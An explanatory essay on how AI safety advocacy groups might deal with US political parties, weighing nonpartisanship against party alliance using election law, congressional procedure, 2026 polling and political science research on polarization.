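# Nonpartisanship or Party Alliance: How AI Safety Advocates Should Deal with Political Parties

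## What choices does an AI safety group have, and where do the US parties stand?

AI safety advocates want governments to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. In the United States, they ask for laws requiring AI companies to test their models, report dangerous results, accept outside inspection or, in the most ambitious proposals, slow down. Only elected politicians can pass such laws, and nearly all of them are Democrats or Republicans, so every advocacy group needs some policy, stated or not, on how to deal with the two parties.

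Events in September 2026 made that choice more urgent. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and Coxon's previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Within a day at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation, according to a tally reproduced in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). President Donald Trump, a Republican, called the warnings a "hoax". Neither party had a settled position on the subject, but it began to look like a party issue.

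### Four ways of dealing with the parties

*Strict nonpartisanship* means advising and lobbying anyone in office without taking part in elections or favoring a party. One example is the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center publishes research and explains AI risks to officials and the public. As a charity, it may not back candidates.

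*Two-party engagement* means openly supporting and opposing candidates in both parties, so that each party has members who are committed to the cause. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, built the political network Public First on this plan, with one campaign committee for each party's candidates. Anthropic gave the network $20 million in February 2026.

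*Partisan alliance* means tying a cause's money, votes and message to one party in return for a place on its agenda. The nearest AI example is Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organization that spent $6.5 million in the 2026 midterm campaign on behalf of candidates who wanted more regulation, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). In November it announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk with voters about AI before the 2028 presidential election. Its chief program officer, Maddie Kriger, said "getting this right is going to be critical to winning people's votes." Tomorrow Together started as a party group and took up AI, whereas a safety group would ally with a party to advance AI safety. The two could support the same bill but split if it stopped winning votes.

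A group can also *follow whichever party holds power*. It courts the current majority, frames its requests in that party's language, and shifts its attention (and any campaign money) when the majority changes. Many corporate political committees give this way because they want access to the people who write the next bill. Strictly nonpartisan groups also concentrate on people in office, but they keep up their contacts with the minority and say the same thing to both parties.

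### What the law allows each kind of group to do

US tax and election law restricts which of these strategies a group can use, and the restriction depends on how its founders registered it.

A *501(c)(3)* organization, or charity, is named after a section of the federal tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, which makes this the easiest kind of group to fund. In exchange, a charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. Endorsing one Democrat and one Republican would still break this rule.

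Charities may lobby, which means pressing legislators on particular bills, but only up to a limit. Under the spending test that most charities can opt into, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $3 million a year can spend up to $300,000 of it on lobbying. It can use at most a quarter of that limit to urge the general public to contact legislators.

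A *501(c)(4)* organization, or social welfare organization, may lobby without limit on issues related to its purpose. It may also endorse candidates and pay for advertisements about them, as long as elections are not its primary activity. The Internal Revenue Service has never set a numerical limit for "primary", and lawyers commonly advise keeping campaign work below half of spending. Donors cannot deduct their gifts, and the group can keep most of their names private.

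A *super PAC* is a committee that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court struck down limits on gifts to groups that spend independently of candidates. In the 2025–26 cycle, one person could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election but could give a super PAC any amount. A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the report may name only that group and not the people who funded it.

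| Vehicle | Role in elections | Lobbying | Strategies open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | None | Limited | Strict nonpartisanship; following power, but only by changing whom it advises |
| 501(c)(4) group | Allowed if secondary | Unlimited on its own subject | All four |
| Super PAC | Unlimited independent spending | Not its purpose | Two-party engagement, partisan alliance, following power with money |

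Advocates often combine these types of organization. A charity does the research, a 501(c)(4) with a similar name lobbies, and a super PAC runs the advertisements, each with its own accounts. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a sister 501(c)(4) for lobbying, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Even with separate accounts, the super PAC can damage the charity's relations with legislators, since one who has just won despite the super PAC's attacks may not care that the charity's researchers were not involved.

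The word "nonpartisan" therefore has two meanings, and readers of a group's website should ask which one applies. As a tax rule, it means only that the organization stays out of candidate elections. A charity can meet that rule while drawing its staff, its donors and all its favored policies from one side of politics. As a political choice, nonpartisanship depends on whom the group briefs, whom it praises and whether it will criticize an ally. A 501(c)(4) that declines to endorse candidates has made that choice because the law allows it to endorse them, whereas a charity that doesn't endorse is only obeying the law.

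### How a bill becomes law, and why that matters here

Any of the 435 members of the House of Representatives or the 100 senators can introduce a federal bill. A committee then holds hearings, amends the text and decides whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. Leaders of the majority party largely control which of the remaining bills the full chamber votes on.

The House and the Senate each pass bills by simple majority, but senators can prolong debate, and ending it on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes. Both chambers must approve identical text before the president signs or vetoes the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

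One large exception to the 60-vote requirement is *reconciliation*. Once the two chambers agree on a budget plan, the Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by simple majority, but its provisions must change federal spending or revenue in more than an incidental way. A rule requiring AI companies to test their models would be hard to pass this way. The Senate could also drop the 60-vote rule by majority vote. Democrats did so for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, but neither party had the votes, or perhaps the will, to do it for legislation in those years.

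A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapses. The Congress elected in 2024 ends on January 3, 2027, after which sponsors must reintroduce any unfinished AI bill and start again in committee. The whole House faces election every two years, so advocates have about a year of ordinary legislating in each Congress before members turn to campaigning.

These rules determine what an alliance can deliver. A party has *workable control* when it holds enough of Congress and the presidency to pass the laws it wants. For most ordinary legislation, that means the House, the presidency and 60 senators, and no party has had all of these since early 2010. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, with races still undecided.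 With those numbers, they would need seven Republican senators to close debate on an AI bill, and 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives to override a veto.

The veto is the harder obstacle until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, expected the new majorities to bring more scrutiny of data centers and their power use, while Trump can still veto any federal bill. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed this constraint in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, arguing that a bill that must survive Trump's veto will have to regulate lightly.

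A congressional majority is still useful to a group allied with it. The majority party chairs the committees, calls the witnesses and can issue subpoenas, and it can write AI provisions into defense and spending bills that a president is reluctant to veto. In a state where one party holds the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, as Democrats do in California, an alliance with that party can be enough to pass a law.

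### What Republican leaders want

Trump's policy is to build faster, regulate less and beat China. After Coxon's resignation, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). By then, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were asking for more government oversight. Trump's allies in the technology industry saw this as a ploy. His former AI adviser David Sacks argued that companies that think AI is moving too fast are free to slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back their competitors (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

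Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, repeated Sacks's argument but also said that "we may need to do something." At the end of September, Johnson joined Trump and several technology executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Other Republicans have moved further from the president. John Thune, the Senate majority leader until the new Congress meets, said guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me", while urging a "light touch". Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have worked on a bill that would require developers of those models to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. In the House, the FRONTIER Act has a Republican lead, Jay Obernolte of California. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened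 an investigation into AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and then the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said a warning by Anthropic's chief executive had shown that "we must slow down development".

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has the clearest presidential ambitions of the Republican dissenters and has pressed for states to regulate AI. He matters more than the number of Republicans who agree with him would suggest, because a serious Republican candidate who wanted AI rules would give the party's worried voters someone to vote for in a primary.

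### What Democratic leaders want

Democrats agree that the matter is urgent but disagree widely about how to respond. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, called in September to "slow down the pace of development". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), pause advanced development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked for federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models. In Basu's summary, the party had no "comparable doctrine" to set against Trump's.

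The party's interest in the subject is also recent. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Two years later, the day after Coxon's resignation, he signed two AI safety bills. On September 18 he followed them with an executive order to speed up a state law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches" that would let developers shut their systems down. Advocates can read this record as proof that a receptive party will eventually support AI safety laws, or as a warning that it could withdraw its support.

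### The likely candidates for 2028

The next president will be able to veto bills from January 2029, so the positions of possible candidates matter more to an advocacy group than those of most legislators. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists eight leading contenders: the Republicans JD Vance, Marco Rubio and Ron DeSantis, and the Democrats Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Jon Ossoff, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg.

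Vice President Vance's position on AI policy is close to Trump's, but he is more suspicious of the companies. He fears that heavy regulation would help China and let the largest firms shut out smaller ones, and he said that the largest firms' appeals for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". A safety group can appeal to his distrust of concentrated corporate power, but it won't find support for licensing or a pause.

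Several Democrats have made specific proposals. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that Senator Ossoff of Georgia called for inspectors in the leading laboratories, legislation and an international AI treaty. Former transportation secretary Buttigieg said that AI "of course" poses a threat to humanity and wants federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, proposed a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut also called for federal action.

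It is less certain how much of this concerns the risks that safety groups care about. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X from accounts tied to 21 possible Democratic contenders. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October. In the same politicians' press releases, technology was the second most common topic, after jobs and the economy, but the mentions clustered around data centers and banning phones in schools. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the work and has an interest in the finding. Even so, the focus on data centers and phones suggests that a party can talk more about AI without talking about catastrophic risks.

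### What voters in each party think

Voters in the two parties are much closer together on AI than their leaders are. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, about two weeks after the warnings reached the front pages. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of the two parties rated human control of AI, protection of workers and technological innovation as highly important goals for government. They differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

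Most Republican voters also want more AI regulation, despite their president's position. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 61% of Republicans favored more regulation in October, compared with 74% of Democrats and 56% of independents. Navigator is a Democratic-aligned pollster, so its wording calls for some caution, but the AP-NORC figures point the same way. Support for regulation differs from *salience*, which is how much attention people pay to an issue. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but rank it behind issues like inflation and the economy, so a Republican who wants AI regulation may still vote on immigration or prices.

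Polls differ on which party has *issue ownership* of AI, meaning which party voters trust more to handle it. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage, and a YouGov poll from the same days also had Democrats ahead. AP-NORC then found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The two-point gap is within the survey's margin of error. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, argues that AI began the election cycle as a "jump ball" and that Trump has since given Democrats the lead. The AP-NORC figures suggest that much of the public had not yet sided with either party.

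### Where the parties divide, and where they do not

Trump and the Democrats disagree most over whether the federal government should regulate advanced AI at all. Congressional Republicans hold a range of positions between the two.

Data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, divide the parties less neatly. Legislators have proposed bans in states with Democratic majorities and states with Republican ones, though by late October only New York had passed a moratorium. Trump wants to build more data centers. Democrats talk more about limits and environmental damage, while Republicans in Congress have focused on electricity bills, with a House proposal called the Ratepayer Protection Act to keep communities from paying for the data centers' power. A safety group has reason to be careful about entering this dispute. Many voters care about it, and 42% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos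 that limiting construction was very important or their most important issue, but a local fight over power lines may do little to make a model safe.

*Preemption* is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so most existing rules are state rules, and overriding them without setting a federal standard would leave very few. Trump and Republican congressional leaders have favored overriding state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Democrats mostly defend these laws, and some of the strongest come from states they govern. Republicans are split, however, because many of their governors and legislators dislike federal interference with states. In July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws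 from a budget bill.

The parties differ little on a narrower set of questions. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The plan to make companies test their most powerful models and report catastrophic risks has sponsors in both parties. Thune said in September that his bill with Klobuchar would return "hopefully soon".

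## Why can one party's support turn the other party against AI safety?

If one party makes AI safety its own cause, the parties may stop agreeing on narrow questions such as testing the most powerful models. *Polarization* occurs when the two parties' politicians or voters move to opposite sides of an issue, and it can happen even on issues they had not disagreed about before. In January 2004 President George W. Bush, a Republican, proposed sending people to Mars. *The Unpersuaded* (Klein, 2012) reports the political scientist Frances Lee's recollection that Democrats had no position on a Mars mission until then. They soon decided that it was a waste of money and attacked it in press releases and on television. The White House had hinted that Mars would feature in the State of the Union address, but left it out. Cost is a fair objection to a Mars mission, and one episode proves little, but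 this one helped Lee form a theory of how presidents divide Congress.

### How support in one party becomes opposition in the other

The process begins when a party adopts an issue and earns credit for it. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, explained why parties want issue ownership, which means that voters trust them more than the other party on a subject. A party can build this reputation over decades, as Democrats did with social programs and Republicans did with taxes and defense, or gain it for a while when the other party governs badly. In Petrocik's theory, campaigns matter mainly because they influence which problems voters have in mind when they choose, so each candidate talks about the problems voters already trust the candidate's party to handle.

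Petrocik tested this on the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports of the campaigns, voters' answers about the country's most important problems, and their votes. Candidates did stress different problems, and election results followed voters' concerns. Those concerns also influenced individual votes after Petrocik accounted for the standard predictors.

If the theory holds for AI, the party that owns the issue gains whenever AI is in the news, so its rival wants to change the subject or remove the advantage. The rival could adopt a similar policy, so that AI no longer distinguishes the parties, or it could attack the policy. Petrocik's evidence shows why a party benefits from owning an issue, but not which response its rival will choose.

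Lee's account of Congress explains why the other party so often attacks. A new law counts as a success for the president's party, and in a two-party system one side's gain is the other's loss. An opposition member who votes for the president's bill therefore helps the president's party win the next election, however good the bill is. Both parties have acted on this logic. In 2005 Bush wanted to move part of Social Security, the public pension system, into private accounts, an idea some Democrats had been open to in the 1990s. Bush's aide Karl Rove, who had an interest in blaming Democrats, told Klein about a sympathetic Democrat who wouldn't negotiate because "my leadership won't let me". Republicans championed a legal requirement to buy health insurance in 1993, and dozens of Republican senators co-sponsored plans containing one over the next decade, but the party turned against it when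 President Barack Obama, a Democrat, proposed it.

Voters often follow their party on AI policy because few of them have studied it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans were. *Support for AI Development*, a project that tracked opinion daily, found that average support was higher among Republicans from December 2024, a month after their party won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. *Support for AI Development* (2024) hypothesizes that people warm to a powerful technology when their own party controls the government. A single change of power can't confirm that, since Trump's friendship with technology executives also became more visible in the same months. If the hypothesis is right, Democrats' support for AI development should rise under the next Democratic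 president.

Groups that dislike the new policy also look for help from the rival party. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reported that by July 2024 some prominent AI investors were championing Trump's campaign and welcomed the contrast with the Biden administration's caution. David Sacks, an investor who raised money for Trump that year, became his AI adviser. A Republican who wants stricter AI rules then has to argue with the party's donors as well as its president. Safety groups that respond by moving closer to the Democrats risk *party capture*, in which a party takes a group for granted because the group cannot credibly threaten to leave.

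### What Frances Lee found in Senate votes

Lee argued in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators often fight over questions that liberals and conservatives broadly agree on, because the parties are competing for power. She first published her evidence in an article, *Dividers, not uniters* (2008).

Her data covered about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, under three Republican presidents and one Democrat. She separated votes on questions that divide liberals from conservatives, such as taxes, from nearly 4,000 votes on questions that do not. Within each group, she compared votes on matters the president had taken up with votes on matters the president had left alone. Because presidents might prefer controversial subjects, she also used a statistical model to control for the subject of the vote and other influences on party voting. With those controls, the parties were still divided more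 on matters the president had taken up.

Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reports that, where ideology was not at stake, 39% of votes fell along party lines if the president had taken no position and 56% did if the president had taken one. Klein puts the lower figure at a third. The effect is large, but 44% of these votes did not split the parties even when the president had taken a position. On ideological questions the parties usually split anyway, and a president's involvement sharpened the divide.

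A column in National Review reported that a president's position raised the likelihood of a party-line vote by 20 to 30 percent on health, labor, defense and immigration, and by more than 65 percent on foreign aid and international affairs. The subjects closest to AI may be the most sensitive. In *Does Presidential Intervention Undermine Consensus for NASA?*, Dreier (2016) wrote that, in Lee's book, space, science and technology showed the greatest increase in partisanship. Dreier, who worked on space policy for the Planetary Society, a space exploration advocacy group, suggested that the next president "speak softly" about Mars. Space has some protection because NASA's centers provide jobs in many states and members of both parties defend them. Rules on AI testing have less of this protection because they bring jobs to very few districts.

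Like a Mars mission, AI was a subject on which neither party had a fixed position a few years ago. But binding rules for companies also raise one of the parties' oldest disputes, over how much the government should regulate business. Lee's finding about unideological subjects therefore applies better to publicly funded safety research and voluntary testing than to licensing or a pause in development, which many Republicans would oppose under any president.

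The causal claim has weak points. Mother Jones noted that the share of Senate votes concerning presidential initiatives had risen from about 15% in the early 1980s to 25%, and asked whether polarization had pushed presidents to take more positions. Lee's controls partly address this objection, but bills in the same subject category can still differ in ways the category doesn't capture. Her data also omit the many uncontroversial bills that the Senate passes without a recorded vote. And her figures cover presidents, the most visible party leaders, so they don't measure what happens when a congressional leader or a little-known advocacy group takes a side.

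Congress has also changed since 2004. Roll Call found that in 2025 a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3% of recorded votes, the highest share in a series that began in 1953, though repeated votes on the same nominations inflate the number. Even so, when most votes split the parties, keeping a bill off the president's agenda probably protects it less than it did in Lee's period.

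### The Biden order and its repeal

President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for national emergencies, to make developers of very large models tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above the models then on the market. The order gave the government no power to stop a model's release. Much of the rest covered subjects such as discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and visas for skilled immigrants.

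The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Some Republicans in Congress also objected that Biden had stretched an emergency law. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in a document that canceled dozens of Biden's actions on many subjects. Three days later he signed his own order to remove barriers to AI development.

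This sequence fits Lee's theory, but it would also fit a party that disliked the policy itself. A poll of nearly 1,000 people, which Robertson reported the same month as the platform, helps to distinguish the two explanations. Only 43% of Republicans wanted Biden's order repealed, but that was 20 points more than among Democrats. When the same poll asked what Trump should do about AI in a second term, 31% of Trump's voters and 30% of Biden's chose the strictest option. In each group, 48% put protecting Americans from AI's harms ahead of beating China. Republicans thus seemed more hostile to a policy with Biden's name on it than to strict rules from their own candidate. The comparison is imperfect because the order also contained provisions on civil rights and labor that the other questions left out.

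Some Republican legislators made a similar distinction. In April 2024 two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The Commerce Department had announced the institute, a testing body, two days after Biden's order. A Senate committee approved the bill that July, but it never became law.

The Trump administration then kept some of what Biden had built. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center the job of evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks. The plan also recommended against regulation, and the administration didn't bring back compulsory reporting. Dislike of Biden can explain why Trump threw out the whole order, including work that his own officials later continued. Opposition to regulation better explains why they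 didn't restore the reporting requirement, since the work they kept was voluntary.

Republican voters did not clearly share that objection to compulsion. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that asked AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. A few weeks later, the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favors stricter rules, polled people on a "formal review process" before companies could widely release their most advanced models. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported it.

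### Did safety advocates cause the split?

On the online forums where they discuss strategy, AI safety advocates have argued for years about Biden's executive order. Some blame their own side for taking technical proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats. They say that when Biden adopted a few of these proposals, Republicans turned against a subject that had been fairly neutral. One participant, who had lobbied Republican staff, thought advocates should have endorsed only measures with sponsors in both parties, which would rule out any executive order. In this view, the order also achieved too little to justify the Republican reaction, since a company could report alarming test results and then release the model anyway.

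Defenders of the order replied that few people expected Congress to act soon, and that waiting seemed dangerous to those who thought time was short. They also said the order had drawn attention to safety testing and made it easier to propose regulating training as well as finished products. Even without further rules, they argued, companies have a strong reason to avoid bad results if they must report them.

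Other critics blame the AI safety movement itself, which they think aligned with Democrats and hired too few conservatives to be credible with Trump's supporters. If they are right, a different order would not have helped much.

Others think advocates had little influence over any of this. They argue that in a two-party system where primaries reward candidates for fighting the other side, any issue that attracts enough attention ends up dividing the parties. Climate change, for example, had prominent champions in both parties before it became partisan. People who hold this view expect AI safety to become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do, so they advise passing useful bills while few voters are paying attention.

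A middle view is that many Republicans rejected Biden's policy, but not strongly. An advocate who met Republican staffers in 2025 found them open to reducing catastrophic risks and waiting to learn the administration's position. Later events mostly support this view. Obernolte, a Republican, sponsors the FRONTIER Act with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. When Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws, other Republicans helped stop them. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, count two failed attempts to put preemption into bills that Congress had to pass. If Biden's order had made AI regulation unacceptable to Republicans, those attempts should have succeeded.

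The critics' case against the advocates also assumes that Biden would have left AI alone without them, which is hard to verify. ChatGPT had made AI a major public subject by early 2023, and most of the order's topics were not the safety groups' priorities, so Biden would probably have issued some AI order anyway. The advocates may have influenced its contents and how readily others associated their cause with it.

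### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Each explanation makes a different prediction about the same events.

| Explanation | If a Republican proposes the same safety rules | If AI attracts much more attention |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans opposed the author | Most Republicans accept them | The parties divide if one of them claims the issue |
| Republicans opposed the content | Most Republicans still resist | The parties divide over how strict the rules should be |
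| Any prominent issue divides the parties | Republicans accept them while few voters notice | The parties divide whoever sponsors the rules |

Attention to AI jumped in September 2026 after Coxon's resignation, and politicians quickly divided by party, but voters did not clearly do the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that in February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. Navigator's October poll, which asked whether people wanted more regulation, found a gap of 13 points. Because the questions differed, the figures don't show that the gap shrank, but they give no sign that it grew.

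The Annenberg survey also shows how much naming a politician can change people's answers. Asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap is almost three times the gap on regulation itself, although it was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey. Partisans readily take sides on AI when asked to compare politicians, but many still hold similar views about the rules. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) likewise found that majorities of both parties support specific proposals, including limits on deepfakes and a treaty to ban AI weapons that fire autonomously.

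State legislatures provide evidence about bills that no president sponsored. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four cases of AI regulation that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both parties often supported these early measures. Legislators did not yet see AI as clearly either party's issue, and they tended to defer to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Sponsors could also avoid existing partisan fights by choosing which established policy field to place a bill in, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects identified with one party, as lobbyists became better organized, and as proposals moved from mild measures to firm regulation.

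This supports the view that advocates' choices matter. It also suggests that a bill's content matters, since tougher proposals produced more conflict. But the study looked only at bills that passed, which probably makes early politics look friendlier than it was. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey. The cases also date from 2019 to 2022, when few voters were following AI, so we can't tell from them whether the same tactics would work on a subject that is in the news every day.

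A survey experiment could isolate the effect of a rule's author by describing the same testing rule to everyone and attributing it at random to Biden, Trump, both parties or nobody. The effect of attention would be harder to isolate, because Trump dismissed the September warnings as a hoax while attention was rising. Lee's theory also applies to that remark, since a president who opposes AI rules gives the other party a reason to want them. Some of the Democrats' new enthusiasm may therefore be opposition to Trump, and it could fade under a Democratic president with an AI boom to protect.

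The bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have been drafting could provide a better test in 2027, because its requirements for developers could stay the same while a Senate with a Democratic majority decided whether to pass it. If Republicans stopped supporting the unchanged bill, that would suggest they feared giving Democrats credit. If they stopped only after Democrats made the rules stricter, they would more likely be objecting to the bill's content.

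## What is the argument for allying with one party?

Advocates can choose to back one party even if they accept that doing so tends to turn the other against AI rules. A party that badly wants a bill will hold a vote as soon as it has enough support to pass it, whereas two parties that mildly approve of the bill may never bring it to a vote. One contributor to an online forum where safety advocates discuss strategy conceded that people find a bipartisan idea more agreeable, but said they are also more likely to ignore it.

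### What a party can do for a cause

A majority party decides which bills reach a vote, and each party decides who runs under its name. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen, Karol and colleagues, 2012) describes parties as alliances of interest groups and activists who want particular things from government. These groups give candidates endorsements, campaign workers and money. They try above all to control nominations, because choosing a reliable candidate is easier than winning over an officeholder who owes them nothing. If this theory is right, a safety group that helped several senators through their primaries would already have allies in the Senate when someone proposed a bill to inspect AI companies.

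A party can also use nominations to enforce its position on an issue. A Republican who favors higher income taxes or a Democrat who favors abortion bans has little chance in most federal primaries. If a party treated support for AI rules the same way, AI companies would struggle to win over its members one at a time.

A party also brings voters who have no view on AI but trust its position. Its congressional staff and friendly think tanks keep working after a bill fails. Democrats failed to pass a national health plan in 1994, kept promising one, and passed one in 2010 without a Republican vote on final passage. Few single-issue groups could have kept pursuing a goal that large for 16 years.

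Some political scientists would expect less from an alliance. Protect Democracy's *How did we get here* (2023), a review of research on parties and groups, also describes John Aldrich's view that ambitious politicians run the parties and make promises to groups to win elections. If Aldrich is right, a safety group's influence would depend on how many votes its issue could win that year. Past attempts at alliance have had mixed results. Republicans courted religious conservatives in the 1970s and made them a lasting part of the party, while the antiwar movement of the same period fought for influence among Democrats and never moved the whole party.

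### An early law or a lasting one

The argument for alliance is stronger if dangerous systems are only a few years away. Suppose an advocate must choose between a one-party law now, which the other party would repeal after four years, and an equally strict two-party law that would start in the sixth year and last. If 60% of the danger falls in the first four years, 10% in the fifth and 30% later, the early law covers twice as much danger. If 20% falls in the first four years and 70% after the fifth, the advocate should wait. The choice also depends on the odds of passage. In the first case, if the early law had only an even chance of passing and the later one were certain to pass, each would cover an expected 30% of the danger.

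These numbers are invented, and they leave out two effects of a partisan law. It may make the later agreement less likely, but it may also produce trained inspectors and procedures that outlast it.

Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. An advocate who expects the worst danger in 2027 or 2028 therefore can't get a federal law from Democrats alone. The argument for allying with one party is stronger in states that one party governs. At the federal level, the sooner an advocate expects danger, the more reason there is to work with the Republicans, who already hold the White House.

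### The case for the Democrats

Supporters of an alliance with Democrats usually start by citing public opinion. At a party conference in Denver in November 2026, the data analyst David Shor described AI as a rare issue on which voters in both parties want regulation, ABC News reported. Tomorrow Together's founders, including Karthik Ganapathy, believe Trump has given Democrats the advantage on an issue that either party could have won.

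Some Republicans concede part of this. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if it wrote what he called Trump's AI accord into law. Spicer had no reason to flatter Democrats. In September, Sargent (2026) had argued from the left, in *Trump's Angry Tirades on AI Accidentally Wreck GOP's Midterm Strategy*, that the president was undercutting Republicans who wanted to appear concerned about AI.

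Democrats also point to what each party has done. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, notes that House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, which the Senate removed. She says the ban would have wiped out safety laws in California and New York and an Illinois law requiring annual independent audits of the leading AI companies. Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states. She also cites more than 40 local votes on data centers in November, nearly all of which favored limits, though people who voted for those limits may not support testing AI models.

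Trahan wants to make the FRONTIER Act much stricter. Her revision would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer had not dealt adequately with a catastrophic risk. The bill has a Republican sponsor, and Trahan describes its aims as a bipartisan consensus, so it is not a reason to work with Democrats alone. An advocate can still take her revision as evidence that a receptive party raises its ambitions once it wins.

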